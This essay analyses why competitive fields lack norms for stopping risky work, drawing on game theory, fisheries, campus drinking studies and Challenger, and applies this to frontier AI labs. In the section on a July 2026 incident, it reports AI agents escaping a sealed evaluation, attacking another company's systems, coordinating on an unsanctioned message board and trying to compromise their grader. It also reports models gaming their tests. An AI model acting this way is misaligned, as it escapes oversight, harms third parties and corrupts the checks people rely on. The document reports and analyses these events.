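# Stopping norms in competitive fields: why they are missing and how institutions create them

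## What a stopping norm is

A stopping norm is a shared expectation that a participant in a competitive field should stop under stated conditions, and that nobody will hold it against them. For example, pilots are expected to break off an unsafe landing and are usually not blamed for doing so. Many competitive fields have no such norm, and participants who stop for safety lose ground to rivals and then have to explain why.

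Professional ice hockey around 1970 was a field of that kind. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) opened *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with a *Newsweek* report on why players didn't wear helmets, even after a blow from a hockey stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. Bobby Hull, a star of the Chicago team, blamed vanity. Many players thought a helmet would make them less effective, and others feared that opponents would laugh at them. One player admitted that it was foolish to play without a helmet but said he did so because the others did. He thought that if the league required helmets, all the players would wear them and "nobody would mind". Don Awrey, who had seen what happened to Green, announced that he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever anyone said, but Schelling notes that Boston television viewers knew he still played without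 one.

These players' behavior is a poor guide to what they wanted. In a popular version of the story, told in a 2005 Taipei Times column, players chose to skate without helmets but almost always voted for a helmet rule in secret ballots. The column cites no ballot, and Schelling's article reports none. The article's evidence is one anonymous player's guess about his colleagues, so support for a rule is plausible but unmeasured.

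The mechanism does not depend on a vote. A player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, or intimidate opponents more, and so improve his team's chances at some risk to himself. Once every player goes without a helmet, no team has an advantage from it, but more players are injured.

A compulsory helmet rule removes the competitive disadvantage of wearing a helmet, because opponents wear them too. It also changes what wearing one means. Schelling observes that a player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing a batting helmet that the league requires. More generally, he argues that wherever people read motives into a choice, how the choice comes about is part of the payoff. He then sets this point aside, and the curves in the rest of his article assume that payoffs depend only on what people choose. For anyone who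 wants to make stopping acceptable, the point matters at least as much as the curves.

### Expectations

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, gives a definition precise enough to test a case against. She starts from a rule of behaviour, a type of situation and a population. The rule is a social norm if enough members of the population meet two conditions. They know that the rule exists and applies to situations of that type. And they prefer to follow it provided that they believe

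- enough others follow it (she calls this an empirical expectation), and
- enough others expect them to follow it, typically because those others think they ought to (a normative expectation). Some people need a further belief, that the others may reward them for complying or punish them for refusing.

A stopping norm is a rule among rivals to stop when an agreed danger sign appears. In Bicchieri's account, people follow a norm provided that others do too, and would drop it on learning that nobody else kept it. A company director who would stop regardless of what competitors did is acting on a moral conviction and doesn't need a norm to do so.

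Her account also shows how a norm changes a contest. Suppose two rivals can each stop or continue. A rival that cares only about its own gain would most like to continue while the other stops, followed by both stopping, both continuing, and stopping alone. It will therefore continue whatever the other does. A rival that follows a cooperative norm would most like both to stop, followed by both continuing, continuing while the other stops, and stopping alone.

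So the norm removes the desire to exploit a rival's stop, but not the fear of being the lone stopper (the participant that stops while its rivals continue). The norm therefore depends heavily on what participants expect of one another. If those expectations fail, Bicchieri writes, people go back to playing the original game.

Under this definition, a norm can exist even if nobody obeys it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, a starving hunter-gatherer people described by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt, and they hunted alone and in secret to avoid sharing. This behaviour makes sense only if everyone recognised a norm of returning favours and sharing food. A company could similarly evade a stopping norm by never running the test whose result would oblige it to stop.

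So if no firm in a field has ever stopped, that is only weak evidence that the field lacks a stopping norm. The danger sign may never have appeared, or firms may have deliberately avoided looking for it. Judging whether the norm exists requires finding out what participants expect of one another.

Bicchieri says only that "enough" people must share the expectation, a deliberately loose requirement because each person has a private threshold. But in a small group, she would expect nearly every member to be a conditional follower of the group's norms. That standard is hard to meet in an industry with a handful of leading firms, where a single open refusal might spoil everyone else's expectations.

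### Legitimacy

Bicchieri's conditions concern the participants. A company that stops also answers to people outside the contest, such as shareholders, customers, regulators, journalists and recruits, and whether they accept the stop is a question of legitimacy. In *Managing Legitimacy*, Suchman (1995) defines legitimacy as a general perception or assumption that what an organisation does is desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms, values and beliefs of the society around it. Most later research follows this definition, but in *Organizational Legitimacy*, a review that Suchman co-wrote, Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016) recommend dropping "desirable" because it invites confusion with status and reputation. The narrower definition suits stopping well, because people have to find it appropriate for a company in that position to stop but don't have to admire the company for it.

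Suchman distinguishes three grounds on which an audience may accept an action. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's own interest, moral legitimacy on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy on whether the action makes sense to it or seems too obvious to question. Deephouse and colleagues add conformity with rules and laws as a further criterion. Being lawful therefore satisfies only one of the four criteria for a stop. A customer who was waiting for the product may still resent it, and an investor may not understand why a healthy company would halt its main project, and so assume the company is in trouble.

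One distinction in the review helps explain why people so readily see stopping as failure. Deephouse and colleagues, following Hirsch and Andrews, separate challenges to an organisation's values from challenges to its performance. A safety stop seldom leads people to challenge the firm's values, since hardly anyone objects to caution as such. Instead, they question its performance, suspecting that it cannot deliver and has found a respectable excuse.

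The other is the old saying that no one ever lost their job by buying IBM. Choosing any other supplier required an explicit justification. In a field without a stopping norm, continuing is likewise the choice that nobody has to defend. A manager who continues with bad results has done what everyone else did, but one who stops must justify the decision even if nothing goes wrong, and perhaps especially then, because nobody sees the accident that stopping prevented.

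Stopping therefore requires both the norm and legitimacy. If the public applauds a company for stopping but its rivals carry on, the company has legitimacy but falls behind. If all the rivals expect one another to stop but their shareholders see stopping as a sign of weakness, each board has a reason to carry on. Each board also knows that the others have the same reason, which undermines the expectation that everyone will stop. Hockey around 1970 had neither the norm nor legitimacy. A player was free to wear a helmet, but he could not expect others to join him, and he could expect spectators and opponents to draw the wrong conclusion.

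A single explanation will not satisfy every audience. Deephouse and colleagues cite work by Lamin and Zaheer, who found that Wall Street and the general public responded differently to the same defences from companies accused of using sweatshop labour. A firm that stops for safety should expect its audiences to differ in a similar way.

### Stops, pauses, limits and pacing

People who argue about stopping often have different things in mind, and four terms help to keep them apart.

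"Stop" is the broadest term and means an end to some activity, whether or not anyone intends to resume it. Schelling mentions an example in a footnote, the end of routine smallpox vaccination for children in the United States. By 1972 the country had had no confirmed smallpox case since 1949, complications from the vaccine were killing six to eight Americans a year, and the Public Health Service no longer recommended routine vaccination for children. The disease was disappearing elsewhere too, so the service had little reason to plan to resume it.

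A pause is a temporary stop of a defined activity, with an end date or an end condition. For example, a referee who halts a hockey game while a player lies injured has called a pause, and everyone on the ice knows what will end it. Without either, observers can't tell a pause from a stop.

A limit lets an activity continue up to a level that participants agree not to pass until they have met some condition. In an example from the law firm Holland & Knight's briefing on agreements among AI companies, if an AI model can exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain rate of success, its developer must obtain specified safety certifications before developing or deploying the model further.

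Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) says explicitly that he does not mean halting training. Companies would keep building models, but would take enough time to make each one safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that it is.

The differences matter most for checking. An outsider can see fairly easily whether a game has resumed. Checking a limit requires a measurement that everyone trusts. Pacing is harder still to check, because a company is visibly at work whether or not it is pacing itself, and an outsider would have to know how fast it would otherwise have gone.

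### Norms, contracts, laws and company policies

A norm is one of several ways to get people to hold back. Schelling writes that people can come to make the restrained choice through an enforceable contract, coercion or a golden rule. A contract binds its signatories, who can sue over a breach. A law binds everyone within its scope and carries formal penalties. A company policy binds one organisation, which can usually rewrite it. Awrey's promise to wear a helmet was like a policy for one person, and it did not last long.

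A social norm in Bicchieri's sense has no formal penalties behind it, and sometimes no penalties at all. Where people do enforce it, they use gossip, open censure, ostracism or dishonour. Yet a law can be ineffective without a supporting norm. Bicchieri opens her chapter by imagining a country where the law forbids bribing officials and many citizens sincerely condemn bribery, but the practice is common and tolerated because people don't expect others to refuse to pay. For the same reason, a statute that allows or even requires a company to stop may not change behaviour.

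The instruments can still reinforce one another. Schelling guesses, without offering data, that motorcyclists wear helmets more regularly and more gladly in states that require them. If he is right, a legal rule can remove the embarrassment of being cautious, which a contract between two firms or a policy inside one cannot easily do.

### Artificial intelligence and the July 2026 incident

The main current test of these ideas is artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A training run produces such a model by using large numbers of processors to adjust its internal values over weeks or months. The first and largest stage, pretraining, teaches the model to predict text. In later stages it often learns by reinforcement, in which it attempts tasks and the training software strengthens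 whatever behaviour scored well. Developers save copies during a run and can halt it and resume later, so stopping is technically easy. But a developer that stops loses time while its rivals keep training.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. By Holland & Knight's account, about 1,200 agents escaped the sealed-off environment meant to contain them. Roughly 95 per cent ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board and tried to compromise the software grading them.

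The law firm calls this the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. It may not have been the first, since Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months an equally wayward but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. This was only one rival executive's forecast, but he argued that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to them. OpenAI paused some of its training, and in September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined him the same day. A question about one company's safeguards had become a question about what competitors should expect of each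 other, and there was no settled norm for that.

### The order of the work

Anyone creating a stopping norm, in AI or elsewhere, first has to identify what keeps people from stopping. If whoever stops first really is worse off, the incentives have to change. If people only believe that everyone else would disapprove, showing them that they are wrong may be enough. The next step is to choose a trigger, the observable condition that starts a stop, and then to decide who may call the stop and how to protect that person afterwards.

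Rivals then need something definite to agree on and a way to check that the others are keeping to it. Their agreement must also comply with competition law, under which agreements between competitors to produce less are generally suspect. Regulators and standards bodies can turn an unusual arrangement into ordinary practice. The stop must also end, preferably in a way that leaves people willing to stop again. The last step is to judge whether an announced stop is real, and the AI pauses of 2026 provide plenty of material for this.

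## Working out whether the payoffs punish whoever stops first

A field in which nobody stops may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each participant does best by continuing whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if all stopped. Or it may be in an assurance game, where each participant would rather stop if confident enough that the others will too. The two can look identical from outside because everyone may continue in both. Reassuring participants that the others will stop can be enough to make them stop in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it has no effect until somebody changes the payoffs.

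### A worked example

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to stop a risky project. Each rates the outcomes by its own interests, and the scores here are arbitrary. If both continue, each gets 2. If both stop, each gets 3, since neither loses ground and the danger passes. If only one stops, it gets 0. Which game they are playing depends on the score for the company that continues alone.

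Suppose a competitor who continues alone gets 4. If the rival continues, continuing yields 2 and stopping yields 0. If the rival stops, continuing yields 4 and stopping yields 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Continuing is better whatever the rival does, so even certainty that the rival will stop doesn't make stopping worthwhile.

Now suppose that a penalty, such as a fine or a loss of customers, cuts the payoff for continuing alone to 2.5. Stopping then yields more than continuing if the rival stops (3 against 2.5), but still yields less if the rival continues (0 against 2). The better choice therefore depends on p, the probability that the rival stops. Stopping yields 3p on average, and continuing yields 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p. Stopping is better when p exceeds 0.8, meaning the company must be more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will stop.

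If someone also guarantees the lone stopper a payoff of 1, the expected payoff from stopping is 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, and the threshold for p falls to two thirds.

| Change to the example | Lone continuer gets | Lone stopper gets | Stopping pays if the rival's chance of stopping exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | no chance is high enough |
| Guarantee only | 4 | 1 | no chance is high enough |
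| Penalty only | 2.5 | 0 | 80% |
| Penalty and guarantee | 2.5 | 1 | 67% |

The general rule appears in Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Write a for the payoff when both cooperate, b for cooperating alone, c for defecting alone and d for when both defect. Cooperating is rational if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

In an assurance game this rearranges to a bar of (d − b) ÷ [(d − b) + (a − c)], where d − b is what a company loses by stopping alone and a − c is what it gains by joining a rival's stop instead of exploiting it. With the penalty in place, these values are 2 and 0.5, which gives 0.8 again. The bar is high because a company loses four times as much by stopping alone as it gains by joining a rival's stop.

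With more rivals, each one must be more likely to stop. Suppose a company has four rivals and no guarantee, and any one of them could spoil the stop for the others by continuing. The chance that all four stop must still exceed 80 per cent. If they decide independently, each must be about 95 per cent likely to stop, because 0.95 to the fourth power is about 0.81. Real rivals watch one another, so their decisions are linked and the requirement for each may be somewhat lower. But if one rival is sure to continue, the chance that all four stop is zero, however reliable the other three are.

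### Three remedies that are not interchangeable

The payoff calculation implies three ways to make stopping worthwhile: penalising those who continue, protecting those who stop, or raising confidence that others will stop. Which one works depends on the game.

In the original prisoner's dilemma, the penalty has to come first, and it has to be big enough. A company that continues alone gets 4 and would get 3 by joining the stop, so a penalty of half a point would still leave it better off continuing. The penalty in the example falls only on a company that continues alone, as when customers desert the one careless supplier, but a legal fine would normally fall on every company that continues. If both companies lose 1.5 by continuing together, their payoff for doing so drops from 2 to 0.5, and the confidence each needs that the other will stop falls from 80 per cent to 50.

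As the table shows, guaranteeing the stopper a payoff of 1 doesn't give a purely self-interested company a reason to stop while the lone continuer still gets 4. The guarantee may still be worth offering, because it makes stopping less painful for a company that has other reasons to stop, and nobody has to punish anyone.

In an assurance game, each side already wants a joint stop but needs confidence that the other will stop too. The obvious way to build that confidence is through checks that let rivals see one another's conduct. Askell and colleagues add that when a company visibly trusts its rival more, the rival has reason to trust it more in return, and that visible distrust tends to be returned in the same way. They therefore recommend some forgiveness, because one misread action could otherwise start a spiral of distrust.

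### Contests that demand more than people want to give

Invented scores show that such a trap is possible, but not that people fall into it. In a 1976 model of the rat race, the economist George Akerlof described how they might. Employers in the model can't directly see how able a worker is, so they judge by the pace of work. Able workers then work faster than they would like to avoid being mistaken for less able ones.

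Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, looked for this pattern in large law firms. Partners share the firm's income, so each gains when the firm promotes associates (lawyers who are not yet partners) who tend to work very hard. Firms judge this tendency by indicators, especially the hours an associate bills to clients. An associate who would prefer a shorter day therefore has to bill long hours to be promoted. The researchers predicted that associates would work inefficiently long hours, and their data from two large firms supported this.

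The law-firm study covers only two firms, and long hours may serve a purpose. *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*, which places the study in the line of Akerlof's work, proposes that demanding long hours helps firms discover new partners sooner. If so, a cap on hours would slow that discovery. Other races may also have benefits, so anyone proposing a stop should find out what the participants gain from the speed.

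The law-firm case illustrates Schelling's point that what others infer from a choice is part of its payoff. An associate who goes home early loses billed hours and also changes what the partners believe about him. If only one firm cut its hours, it could have a similar problem, because it might attract the applicants who least wanted to work hard.

### A compulsory stop that made the race worse

In the halibut fishery off Alaska, the authorities made everyone stop for most of the year, and fishing became more dangerous. They shortened the season to keep the total catch within a limit. *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries* (Kotlarov, 2018), a history from the US fisheries service, puts the season at about 125 days in 1975. By 1980 the fleet had many more boats with much greater fishing power, and the season was down to about 25 days. By the late 1980s thousands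 of vessels were racing one another in a "derby" of two or three days.

The closures bound every boat equally but left the fish to whoever caught them first, so each day of closure made the remaining days more valuable. A skipper who stopped alone to wait out a storm could expect to earn almost nothing, since the season might end before the wind dropped. Clem Tillion, a fisherman for decades, told the radio reporter Jiang (2019) that people fished on derby days whatever the weather, even if they were ill or the boat was in poor shape. Small vessels were especially at risk when an opening fell in bad weather, according to the Alaska Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission. The derby also didn't reliably protect the fish, because the fleet regularly took more than the limit.

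In 1995 the government introduced individual fishing quotas, which gave each holder a share of the year's permitted catch. *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* (Knapp) describes a fishery that had previously taken its catch in two or three 24-hour openings. The first season under quotas ran from 15 March to 15 November (Federal Register 1995). A skipper who stayed in port now kept his share even if others went out in a gale. Quotas protected skippers who stopped and also removed most of the reward for continuing alone, so they could work where a guarantee by itself would not.

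Knapp reports that search-and-rescue cases and deaths in the halibut fishery then fell sharply. Quotas may not explain the whole decline, because a 1988 federal law had already made safety training and emergency equipment compulsory on fishing vessels.

The sablefish fishery off the US West Coast provides stronger evidence about the mechanism. According to the broadcaster KQED, it had a nine-day season in 1994 and adopted quotas in 2001. In *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety*, Pfeiffer and Gratz (2016) estimated how the switch to quotas affected fishermen's willingness to start a trip in poor weather, rather than counting accidents. The average yearly rate of fishing on high-wind days fell by 79 per cent. NOAA Fisheries' *Dangerous Fishing May Be Endangered* (2016) adds that the rate of safety incidents reported by the Coast Guard fell by 87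 per cent. Pfeiffer's explanation is that under the old rules any delay, for weather or anything else, meant that someone else took the fish.

One fishery may not be typical, so Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan (2022), in *A Safer Catch?*, repeated the analysis for eight US fisheries and compared them with similar ones that had kept their rules. Risk-taking generally fell after quotas began, and it fell more where the season lengthened more. That fits the payoff account well, because a skipper who waits for better weather gives up little in a long season.

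The remedy left some people worse off. According to *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish*, the number of people holding halibut quota fell from 4,829 at the start to about 2,772, and the number of vessels from 2,057 to 1,090. Kotlarov notes that the programme moved value from fish processors to fishermen, and that some researchers blame it in part for the decline of remote fishing communities. Before it began, nearly everyone agreed that something had to change, but there was little agreement on what. Protecting whoever stopped first meant deciding who owned a share of the catch, which is much harder to settle than a closing date.

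A pause in another industry could cause the same kind of race as the fishing derby. If everyone must stop until a fixed date and the prize still goes to whoever is ahead afterwards, participants have reason to rush before the pause and prepare to sprint when it ends. The analogy is imperfect because a fishery divides a fixed catch, while most industries can grow. Even so, anyone planning a joint stop should ask how it would change the value of the time before and after it.

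### The payoffs in AI development

For AI, the four payoffs have to be inferred from indirect evidence. Askell and colleagues, all of whom worked at OpenAI at the time, gave reasons in 2019 to fear a race to the bottom on safety. They count delaying a release and abandoning an unsafe project as parts of responsible development, so their analysis covers stopping. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company that cuts its safety work to go faster improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's. Its competitors then have a reason to cut safety work too. They may all finish in roughly the places they would have had anyway, but with more dangerous systems, and in the extreme case winning is worth almost nothing.

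Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. The paper's most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make an established industry bear more of the cost of its failures. It expected those pressures to be weaker in AI, for reasons that still seem sound:

- buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and developers may misjudge it themselves
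- much of the harm falls on people who are neither the company nor its customers, and a very large harm could exceed what the company is able to pay.

Close competition makes this worse, because a small gain in speed is then more likely to change who leads.

The paper is more tentative than its frequent use in arguments about AI races suggests. It leaves open whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem at all, and presents its analysis as covering the more pessimistic scenarios, in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage. It also cites findings that latecomers often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes in the market. Where that is true, a company that stops alone gets a payoff well above 0.

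Companies that interact repeatedly can also reward restraint and retaliate against cheating, which can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt (another name for the assurance game). But if progress becomes so fast that a single lead decides the outcome, there may be no later round in which to retaliate.

### The case that the market already rewards caution

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks that developers need no pact. Days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, Zuckerberg replied on X that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at the pace that safety requires (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He argued that people won't want agents that depart from their instructions, that companies are liable for harm, and that trust will increasingly decide which models succeed (Mathur,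 *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026). He warned that labs which neglected this risked falling behind (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Later that month he told NBC News that there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right" (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026).

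His example was Meta's own Muse model. According to ABC News, he said the company held it back for several months to make it safer and more secure, without first asking its rivals to do the same.

If he is right, each developer does better by stopping, whatever its rival does, so this is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. For example, each company might still get 3 if both stop and 2 if both continue, but because customers reward the careful company, a lone stopper would get 2.5 and a lone continuer only 2. An agreement would add little, and negotiating one could delay stops that companies would have made anyway.

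The argument is strongest for faults that customers notice in products they use, and much weaker for dangers that arise before anything is on sale. OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that a Meta model had also hacked another company, days before Zuckerberg's essay appeared. One breach can't prove that the incentives are too weak, because firms with every reason to be careful have accidents too. But one would expect customer pressure to fail when the harm falls on outsiders. The Muse delay shows that a company can survive postponing one release, which is a smaller sacrifice than halting the development of its best model.

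In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a different argument from competition, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He says a company can show that a responsible practice is workable and then use market-like pressure to spread it. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, he writes, many of whom joined because of such a practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. In payoff terms, the first company to act gains staff and reputation, and those that hold out begin to lose them.

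This mechanism is plausible and needs no agreement between rivals. The evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company's success, with no figures on how many practices spread or how burdensome they were. A rival can copy a published safety method without giving up much and keep its place in the race, but it would give up more by copying a six-month halt. Amodei calls the race to the bottom "very real". He also admits a tension in the strategy, because it works best for a company in the lead, but being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The same essay proposes legislation with speed limits on AI development, which would be unnecessary if good examples were enough.

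### What would show which game it is

Developers' statements are weak evidence of their payoffs. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) quotes Anthropic's expectation that "we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other frontier developers verifiably did so. If the statement is sincere, Anthropic prefers a joint stop to continuing alone, as in an assurance game or something very close to one. But a company that meant to continue would have reason to make the same statement, because it gains if its rival stops. In the worked example, its payoff rises from 2 to either 4 or 2.5.

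Support for a law that binds everyone doesn't distinguish the two games either, because participants in both prefer a joint stop to a joint race. Nor does past inaction. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead attributes this to the labs' lack of confidence that others would follow, which fits an assurance game, but labs in a prisoner's dilemma would also have ignored the letter.

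A developer's behavior once it knows that a rival has really stopped would be more informative. Rushing to take the rival's customers and staff would suggest a prisoner's dilemma, while voluntarily slowing down as well would suggest an assurance game. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 gave rivals a chance to respond, though a short or partial pause may give them little to respond to.

If Meta published how many users, sales and recruits it lost because of the Muse delay, outsiders could start to estimate how far above 0 the lone stopper's payoff lies. If large customers left developers whose agents had broken into other companies' systems, that would be a real market penalty, but it would still have to exceed what those developers gained by moving fast.

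A developer can also reveal its preferences by agreeing, for instance, to forfeit a large sum if it continues after its rivals have verifiably stopped. This offer is more credible than a statement of support because it costs a developer little if it intends to stop too, but a lot if it plans to exploit its rivals' stopping.

A developer with a long lead, one struggling to catch up and one that sells mainly to cautious businesses could each have different payoffs, so they may not all be in the same game. An average across the industry would then mislead. If a joint stop needs everyone, a penalty or guarantee has to be large enough to persuade the developer with the most to gain by continuing alone.

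## Working out whether people only believe that stopping is unacceptable

A company sometimes carries on even though the payoffs would allow it to stop, because the people in charge expect everyone else to disapprove of stopping. They may be right, or their colleagues and rivals may privately think that stopping would be sensible and keep quiet for the same reason. The payoff test can't distinguish between these cases, but a confidential survey may.

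### Doubts that people keep to themselves

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately reject a practice but wrongly believe that most others accept it. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) measured it at Princeton University in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus*. They asked 132 undergraduates how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On a scale from 1 to 11, the students rated themselves at 5.3 on average and the average student at 7.0. If they had judged one another correctly, the two figures would have been about the same.

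*Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes an earlier study by Perkins and Berkowitz that found a similar gap with a different question. Students picked one of five statements to describe their own view of drinking and one to describe the general attitude on campus. For their own view, almost two thirds chose a moderate statement that getting drunk occasionally was fine if it didn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20 per cent chose either of the two more permissive statements, yet over 60 per cent thought one of those two described the campus.

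The error can sustain itself. Students know their own misgivings about drinking but see only what others do, so each one who joins in gives the rest more evidence that everyone is comfortable with it. Prentice and Miller also found that male students' private attitudes moved over time towards the view they wrongly attributed to the average student. Support for stopping may likewise fade if nobody voices it.

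Engineers reviewing a worrying test result could get into the same position. Each might think the project should stop, notice that nobody else looks alarmed, and say nothing.

Schroeder and Prentice tested whether exposing the error changes behaviour. They randomly assigned 452 new Princeton students to one of two types of discussion group. In one, students saw and discussed the data on how people misjudge one another's comfort with drinking. In the other, they discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, students from the first type of group reported drinking significantly less than the others. Further results suggest that the first discussion weakened the pressure to conform.

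The result is encouraging, but only some of the students answered the follow-up, and they reported their own drinking. They had also just arrived on campus and had no settled habits there, so an industry with long-established habits might be harder to change. Later campaigns that publicised students' real drinking norms have had mixed results.

### Escalation and normalisation

Stopping can also look like failure to the person who would have to order it, whatever colleagues think. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had 240 business students play an executive with $10 million of research money to give to one of a company's two divisions. Some chose the division themselves, and others read that a predecessor had chosen it. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly, and asked them all to divide another $20 million between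 the two divisions. Students who had made the choice themselves and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million on average. The averages for the other groups ranged from about $8 million to $9.5 million.

Researchers call this escalation of commitment. Staw proposed that people spend more to justify what they have already spent. His students were handling imaginary money, and giving more to a struggling division is sometimes the right decision. Even so, the experiment is a reason to doubt an executive's judgement about whether to stop a project they launched, because stopping may feel like admitting that the launch was a mistake.

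A whole organisation can also lose the ability to see that it should stop. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped past the rubber seals in a booster rocket on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers had first found damage to such a seal in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They analysed the damage and concluded that the remaining safety margin was sufficient, and flights continued. Each safe return made it easier to accept the next case of damage. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually accepts what its own standards once treated as a warning. She concluded that the managers had mostly followed their rules and had not knowingly gambled with lives.

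On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised waiting for warmer weather because cold stiffened the seals. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers conferred privately and withdrew the advice. Engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that evening they had to prove that it was unsafe. They were also objecting to a risk that their own organisation had accepted flight after flight.

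AI developers could drift in a similar way. Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that models trained by reinforcement learning get better at gaming their tests as they become more capable. A developer that had seen several models cheat this way, and had released them without disaster, might stop treating cheating as a reason to delay a release.

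### How outsiders read a stop

Investors, customers and recruits usually can't see why a company has stopped, so they guess from what they know of other companies. Suppose that 20 of every 100 projects in a field are failing and that half of the failing ones stop. Of the 80 sound projects, only one in 20 stops for safety. Ten failing projects and four sound ones then stop, so an investor who hears that a project has stopped should put the chance that it is failing at 71 per cent.

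Now suppose that a stopping norm takes hold and one in four sound projects stops for safety. Ten failing projects and 20 sound ones then stop, so the chance that a stopped project is failing drops to 33 per cent. Stopping has become weaker evidence of trouble, even though the investor is no more generous than before. The first companies to stop for safety therefore face the most suspicion, and their stops reduce it for later companies. These early companies can reduce the suspicion they face by publishing evidence that a failing project couldn't supply, such as results showing that the model works well but evades its safeguards.

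Real market reactions are hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares first fell below their stock-market launch price on 24 November 2026, the day Mills reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought unreleased models too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* notes the coincidence, but nothing links the two events. A drop just after a company announced a delay would be clearer evidence.

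Customers may be more tolerant of a stop than executives suppose. In an August survey by Just Capital (2026), 72 per cent of Americans supported pausing or slowing AI development to evaluate each model release more carefully. Among people who used AI every day, 78 per cent did, and 72 per cent said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. But the question mentioned the benefit of slowing down, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. Customers who approve of a pause may still switch to a rival during it. Daily users were also the most worried about the drawbacks. Among them, 46 per cent thought more competition from Chinese models would be a major problem, compared with 33 per cent of all Americans.

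An ambitious engineer may avoid a company whose main project has halted, but carrying on can also drive people away. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

### Asking people privately

To find out whether a field has hidden support for stopping, a researcher has to ask its members two questions about the same specific case and compare the answers. For example, the researcher might ask engineers in confidence whether they would approve of a three-month stop if a particular safety test failed, and then what percentage of their colleagues would approve. When people know one another's views, the average guess comes close to the true percentage. If 70 per cent of engineers would approve but the average guess is 30 per cent, engineers are underestimating their colleagues' support for the stop.

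Managers should answer the same questions, and engineers should also guess the managers' answers. Engineers may guess their peers' views correctly but misjudge the views of the people who can promote or dismiss them.

| Own views | Guesses about others | What the pattern implies |
|---|---|---|
| Most would approve of a stop | Most others would disapprove | Pluralistic ignorance: publish the result |
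| Most would approve | Most others would approve too | Misperception isn't the obstacle: look at payoffs, fear of punishment and who has authority |
| Most would disapprove | Most others would disapprove too | Real disagreement or a normalised danger: have outsiders check the evidence |
| Most would disapprove | Most others would approve | Public support is hollow and may vanish when a stop is due |

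The comparison can mislead, because people who exaggerate their own caution to look responsible will produce a gap even if they are right about their colleagues. The two questions are also of little use for detecting normalisation, since people who have grown used to a danger will sincerely answer that nothing is wrong. An outsider can detect it by comparing the results a team now accepts with the limits it wrote down at the start. To detect escalation, an outsider can compare how the people who launched a project and those who inherited it judge the same evidence.

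Fear of punishment can also keep people quiet even when they know their colleagues agree with them. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company if they wanted to keep their vested shares, according to The Information. Publishing a survey wouldn't have given those employees the protection they needed to speak.

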